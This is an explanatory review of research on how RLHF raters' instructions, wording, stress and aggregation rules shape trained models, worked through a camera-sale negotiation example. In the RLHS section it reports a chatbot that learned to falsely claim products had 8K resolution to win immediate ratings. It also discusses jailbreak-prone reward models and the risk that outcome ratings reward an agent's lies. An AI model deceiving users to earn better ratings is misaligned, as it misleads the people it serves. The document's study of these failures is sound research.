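The most detailed evidence comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people compared pairs of short routes across a grid in a simple driving game. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Raters can judge a route by its score so far, or by how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible play. A route that turns away from the destination to pick up a coin may have the higher score so far and still reflect poor decisions.

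The camera sale has the same ambiguity. If a buyer offers $760 for a camera that cost the seller $600, accepting secures a $160 profit, while refusing secures nothing yet. Refusing is still the better decision if the buyer is likely enough to pay $820. Raters who judged replies only by the profit secured so far would teach a model to settle early.

The researchers tried to move raters towards one standard or the other by showing them the relevant numbers, training them to apply the standard, or only rewording the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a follow-up, they trained raters on the driving game and then had them judge a different game. The table shows how often raters' choices matched each standard, with and without the change.

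| Change | Matched score so far | Matched quality of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training raters | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training raters, then switching games | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Rewording the question moved raters about 10 percentage points towards judging by the score so far, and training moved them about twice as far. Neither had as large an effect on the quality of decisions, partly because raters already leaned towards that standard. In another follow-up, which used a game with random events, neither of two new wordings significantly shifted raters towards the standard it was meant to encourage.

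Instructions seem able to override raters' own views. People trained to judge by the score so far followed that rule in most of their choices, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Those trained to judge decisions averaged 6.3. A developer could probably get raters to reward concessions they dislike, or penalize concessions they like.

The results are less certain than they look. Apart from the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their hundreds of choices as independent observations. The participants also knew exactly what every move was worth, whereas a rater doesn't know how likely a camera buyer is to pay more.

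Changing raters' choices didn't always improve what a model learned from them, either. Raters trained to judge routes by the score so far did so, but the reward functions fitted to their choices often led to poor driving. The researchers traced part of the problem to missing data, since results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons in which only one of the two routes reached the destination. Better instructions for rating negotiations could fail in the same way if the data contained few pairs in which only one reply closes a deal.

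Small differences in wording can unintentionally change people's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a 100-point scale. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing, but their mean ratings differed by an average of 17.7 points. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant, so the survey gives a reason to test wordings but doesn't show how much they usually affect ratings.

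A developer could run such a test cheaply. Lambert describes a typical data contract as lasting about six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration. During those weeks, the developer could give half the raters a different question to see whether it changes how often they choose responses containing threats or concessions.

### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that people were more likely to insist on a fair share of money, even when it cost them money, if they thought their decisions would train an AI. They continued to do so after learning that the training had ended. The paper's five studies used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants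 and used sums between $1 and $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

This is the closest experiment to rating a negotiator for training, because refusing a poor offer is a form of toughness. But the participants were making their own decisions, not comparing replies, and what they insisted on was fairness. If raters did the same in the camera sale, they might teach a model to refuse $620, which gives the buyer nearly all the possible gain, and to accept $725, which splits it evenly. (The buyer would pay at most $850.)

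Some of this firmness could be strategic. Someone who expects to bargain against the trained AI would gain by teaching it to accept low offers, while someone who won't meet it again has no such motive. In *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, some participants trained an AI to respond to their own later proposals, and others trained one to respond to other people's. This design could separate the two cases, and it would also work with raters of camera replies.

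### Stress

Working conditions may also influence ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any advice. This hypothesis is untested. The supporting evidence concerns strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. It doesn't show that raters of model replies are strained or that strain changes their choices.

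The hypothesis predicts the largest effect in conversations about distress or loneliness and almost none in neutral ones, so a calm discussion of a camera's price should barely change. An upset seller might get a more validating reply, but the hypothesis doesn't predict that models will be tougher. The reply could offer a kind word before suggesting a sensible compromise, or it could agree that the buyer deserves a harsh answer.

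The paper's arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply. The share of all judgements favouring that kind of reply then rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15), for instance from 50% to 53%. Under the idealised tuning formula with β = 0.1, a model that began by giving two replies equally often would respond to that 53% preference by giving the favoured one about 77% of the time.

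Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove those 3 points, because averaging cancels errors that go in different directions and this shift always goes in the same one. Shared conditions also make raters' answers less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a team, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

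### Four changes to the rating task

A developer who wanted ratings to reflect good bargaining could have raters judge from both parties' sides, show them the final outcome, ask them to score threats and consistency separately, or show them the reason for a concession. Of these changes, only showing raters the outcome appears to have been tested, and that was not on negotiations. The likely effects of the other three are inferences.

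**Judging from both sides.** Raters told to think like the buyer, as in the AgoraBench survey, have no reason to care what happens to the seller. A developer could ask them to consider both sides, but this can easily make a model useless to the side it represents. Any camera price between $600 and $850 gives the two sides a combined gain of $250, so a rater who weighs them equally has reason to care only whether they make a deal, not at what price.

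Suppose the seller can take $610 now or hold out for $820 with a 90% chance of success. Holding out gains the seller $198 on average, while accepting gains $10. A rater who weighs both sides equally would still favour $610, because a guaranteed combined gain of $250 is better than a 90% chance of the same gain.

Giving the buyer's gain less weight limits the damage. The table shows how likely the buyer must be to pay $820 before it is worth refusing $760.

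| Weight on the buyer's gain | Chance of success needed to refuse $760 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | Refusing is never better |

Even at half weight, the model would refuse $610 in the earlier example. Raters won't do these sums, so the developer would need to turn the chosen weight into plain guidance, such as "prefer the reply that is better for the seller unless it treats the buyer badly".

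**Showing the outcome.** Raters who know how a negotiation ended don't have to guess which reply would work. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this idea on shopping advice in *RLHS* (2025). A chatbot advised simulated customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the rater. In one version it judged the advice immediately, and in the other it first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

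Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the actual benefit to customers. One chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of the trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
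| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, even though one gave much worse advice. This supports the concern that a rater who sees only a single reply about the camera can't tell how well it will work.

The gain in honesty may not carry over to bargaining. A shopper who learns the outcome discovers that the chatbot misled them, but in the camera sale, a seller's lie about a rival buyer misleads the person buying the camera. A rater judging on the seller's behalf would see only that the lie raised the price. Showing raters the outcome could therefore reward lying, unless they also learned which claims were false and were told to penalise them.

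Luck can also mislead raters who see only one simulated ending. If refusing $760 has a 60% chance of leading to a sale at $820, it earns $132 on average, less than the $160 from accepting. But 60% of these raters would see the refusal succeed, and they might well prefer it. Raters should therefore see several simulated endings or their average. The simulated buyers also have to be realistic, as they do when a model trains on outcomes.

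**Scoring threats and consistency separately.** If a rater prefers the firm camera reply, the developer can't tell whether the rater liked the price, the threat or the seller's refusal to go back on their word. Separate scores would keep this information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show how mixing ratings based on different standards can hide it. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They fitted reward models to each kind of choice and to both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

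The reward model for helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined one. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies to ordinary questions. With separate scores, a developer can decide that serious harm outweighs helpfulness, instead of leaving that decision to the mix of data. They could also decide how much an effective threat should count against a negotiator.

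The penalty's weight is hard to choose because a small change in it can have a large effect on the model. If 60% of raters prefer the firm camera reply, its reward is 0.405 higher. At β = 0.1, the model gives the firm reply 74% of the time if 0.3 is subtracted for the threat, but only 28% of the time if 0.5 is subtracted.

A penalty could also discourage useful honesty. "Someone else is coming to buy it at six" puts pressure on the buyer, but it may be true, and the buyer would want to know. Rewarding consistency also has a drawback, because a seller who learns that the camera is faulty should lower the price even after calling $900 final. Raters would need to distinguish false threats from fair warnings, and broken promises from reasonable changes of mind.

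**Showing the reason for a concession.** Raters might stop penalising the seller for accepting $820 if they knew that a rival buyer had dropped out, just as voters in Levy and colleagues' study forgave a retreat when it was explained. The seller may not want to tell the buyer, because that would reveal that nobody else wants the camera, but a developer could put the information in a note that only the rater sees.

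The note should come from the facts of the scenario, not the model, because training would otherwise reward the model for inventing good excuses. Liang and colleagues take a similar precaution by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation that produces the outcome.

Raters may forgive too much even when the reason given for a concession is true. The voters liked a justified retreat better than a carried-out threat, and raters who reacted the same way might reward any concession with a respectable explanation, even when the seller could have gotten a higher price. The note could reduce this risk by also stating how likely the buyer was to pay more.

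### Turning disagreement into one score

Raters who follow the same instructions will still disagree. Suppose they compare three replies to the $700 offer: a threat to sell the camera to someone else, a compromise at $820, and a capitulation that accepts $700. 55% of them rank the threat first, the compromise second, and the capitulation last. The other 45% rank the compromise first, the capitulation second, and the threat last. The table shows how often each reply wins.

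| Reply | Against threat | Against compromise | Against capitulation | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Compromise | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Capitulation | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The threat beats each of the other replies, so it would win a series of majority votes. But the compromise has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to capitulation.

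If raters see all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives the compromise the highest score. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and replies with higher scores are then predicted to win more often, so the reply with the most wins scores highest. No set of scores reproduces all three results exactly. The best fit implies that 63% of raters prefer the compromise to the threat, though only 45% do.

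If raters see only the threat and the compromise, the threat gets the higher score. The choice of pairs can therefore affect the model's behavior more than the raters' opinions do. With all three pairs and β = 0.1, a model that initially gave the three replies equally often would offer the compromise more than 99% of the time. With only threat–compromise pairs and the same β, a model that initially gave those two replies equally often would make the threat about 88% of the time.

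With a mixture of pairs, the order switches once threat–compromise pairs make up more than about 69% of the data, assuming the other two kinds are equally common. This could easily happen in practice because, as Lambert explains, developers prefer to collect comparisons of the model's own recent replies. A model that rarely capitulates will produce few pairs containing a capitulation, so its training data may favour the threat. The ranking could reverse from one batch to the next without any rater changing their mind.

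Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that a reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting score that here means a reply's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes that the model can give any reply any score and is fitted to unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. The result holds whenever something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater is or which standard they applied, is missing from the model's input.

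The Borda count isn't biased towards compromise. In a second example, an insult replaces the capitulation, and 55% of raters rank the compromise first, the threat second and the insult third. The other 45% rank the threat first, the insult second and the compromise third. The compromise beats the threat by 55 to 45, but the threat has the higher average win rate, at 72.5% against 55%. Adding a very harsh reply helps the threat in the same way that adding a very soft one helped the compromise.

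Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 55% in the original example who like the threat best pretend to prefer capitulation to compromise. The compromise's average win rate falls to 45% and the capitulation's rises to 50%, so the threat comes first with 55%. Raters would have to coordinate to do this on a large scale, but the ultimatum game experiments suggest that people do change their choices to influence an AI.

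The Borda count also ignores much of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Training on users' choices would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few who need them. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average strength of people's preferences from their choices alone, so asking raters how strongly they feel would help.

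### Other ways to combine answers

A developer can give groups of raters equal weight whatever their size. In the original example, if the 55% and the 45% each get half the weight, the threat and the compromise tie when compared directly. The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. For example, giving men and women equal weight would change nothing if both groups were split 55 to 45.

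Group balancing can also make a model tougher. Suppose 10% of raters are hawks who choose the firm camera reply 95% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time. The firm reply then wins 45.5% of all comparisons. If a model initially gave both replies equally often, tuning it at β = 0.1 would make it give the firm reply about 14% of the time. If the two groups had equal weight, the firm reply's weighted win rate would be 67.5%, and the tuned model would give it more than 99% of the time. Balancing would therefore give a hawkish minority extra influence, as human representatives seem to do.

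Another rule is to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose each group gives 2 points to its favourite reply, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. The threat gets 0 points from the 45% group and capitulation gets 0 from the 55% group, but the compromise gets at least 1 from each, so it is the best single reply under this rule.

But language models can vary their replies. A model that threatens a third of the time and compromises the rest gives each group an average of 1.33 points, so the rule oddly ranks it above one that always compromises. The rule also requires a way to compare points between groups. A reward model's scores don't provide one, because the gap between two scores can be large for a group that chooses very consistently but doesn't care very much.

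A developer can also preserve the disagreement among raters. If 55% of raters prefer one reply and 45% prefer another, and the model starts out equally likely to give either, tuning at β = 1 would make it give the first 55% of the time and the second 45%. That may suit a chatbot writing poems, but a camera seller probably doesn't want an agent that makes threats at random. It would be more useful to detect that raters disagree about threats and ask the seller whether to make one.

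Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning can help with this. Their reward model gives each reply a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. The threat in the original example would have many high and many low scores, while the compromise would have scores closer together. On HH-RLHF, one version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the replies themselves when the data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower share for the mixed data shows that the method detected the mixed standards without anyone labelling them.

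The researchers then judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that some raters strongly dislike.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of choice | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

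The new model did better than the standard one only with cautious scoring. It did worse when the researchers used its average score, so keeping the range was not enough by itself. In bargaining, cautious scoring would probably favour the compromise over the threat, but it could also penalise any refusal that a minority of raters found rude, even when refusing was clearly right for the seller. The researchers tested only reward models, so the results don't show how a language model tuned on these scores would behave.

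### When raters share a preference or the buyer has no say

Reweighting groups of raters can't reverse a preference that every group shares. If raters judged like the voters in the seven-country experiment, then in every country refusing after a threat would beat accepting $820. Refusal would therefore win however the countries were weighted, and also under a rule that maximised the satisfaction of the least satisfied country.

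Weighting matters much more at the first message. In the same estimates, the threat ranks above the other reply in Nigeria and below it in Israel, so a developer could make either reply win by changing the mix of countries. Better aggregation can therefore help settle disagreements about whether to make threats, but addressing a widespread dislike of backing down calls for different instructions or more information about the concession.

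Aggregation also can't account for people who never rate anything. If every rater judges for the camera's seller, the buyer's interests don't appear in the data, however fairly the developer combines the answers. The developer could hire some raters to take the buyer's side, but if both sides had equal weight, their price preferences would largely cancel out, and the tuned model could again accept $610 just to get a deal.

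### Training models to deliberate

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a language model by giving two copies of it opposing goals and having them try to agree on a response to a dilemma. In one dilemma, a therapist learns that an innocent person is in prison for a client's crime. One copy is told to protect the client's confidentiality and the other to seek justice for the prisoner. The copies have up to seven rounds to agree on a plan.

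The method uses AI judges instead of human raters. One judge decides whether the copies have agreed. Another scores the plan from 0 to 5 on how well it promotes "Collective Agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scores 0. One copy is then trained on these scores with GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the bargaining studies.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 dilemmas. During training, the share of negotiations that reached agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's plans with the original model's and judged the trained model better at resolving the conflict in 57% to 63% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The trained model's scores on tests of general ability changed little.

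A version trained towards the same values but without negotiating did worse than the original model at resolving conflicts, winning about 40% of comparisons. This suggests that training a model to have cooperative values may not make it good at reaching agreements. But the researchers didn't test which parts of their method caused the improvement, and no people judged the plans.

The results also don't show that the model became better at bargaining on someone's behalf. The prompts told both copies to consider the other's goal, and the researchers acknowledge that faster agreement could reflect premature compromise. Scoring failed attempts as zero adds to this risk. GRPO compared attempts in groups of eight. If seven reach plans that score 4 and one fails, training discourages the failed attempt seven times as strongly as it encourages each of the others.

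A camera seller trained this way could learn that any deal is better than none. To prevent this, the training would need to give each side a limit, reward only deals that respect both limits, and include cases where walking away is right. For example, if the camera cost the seller $600 and the buyer can pay at most $580, the seller should politely end the conversation.
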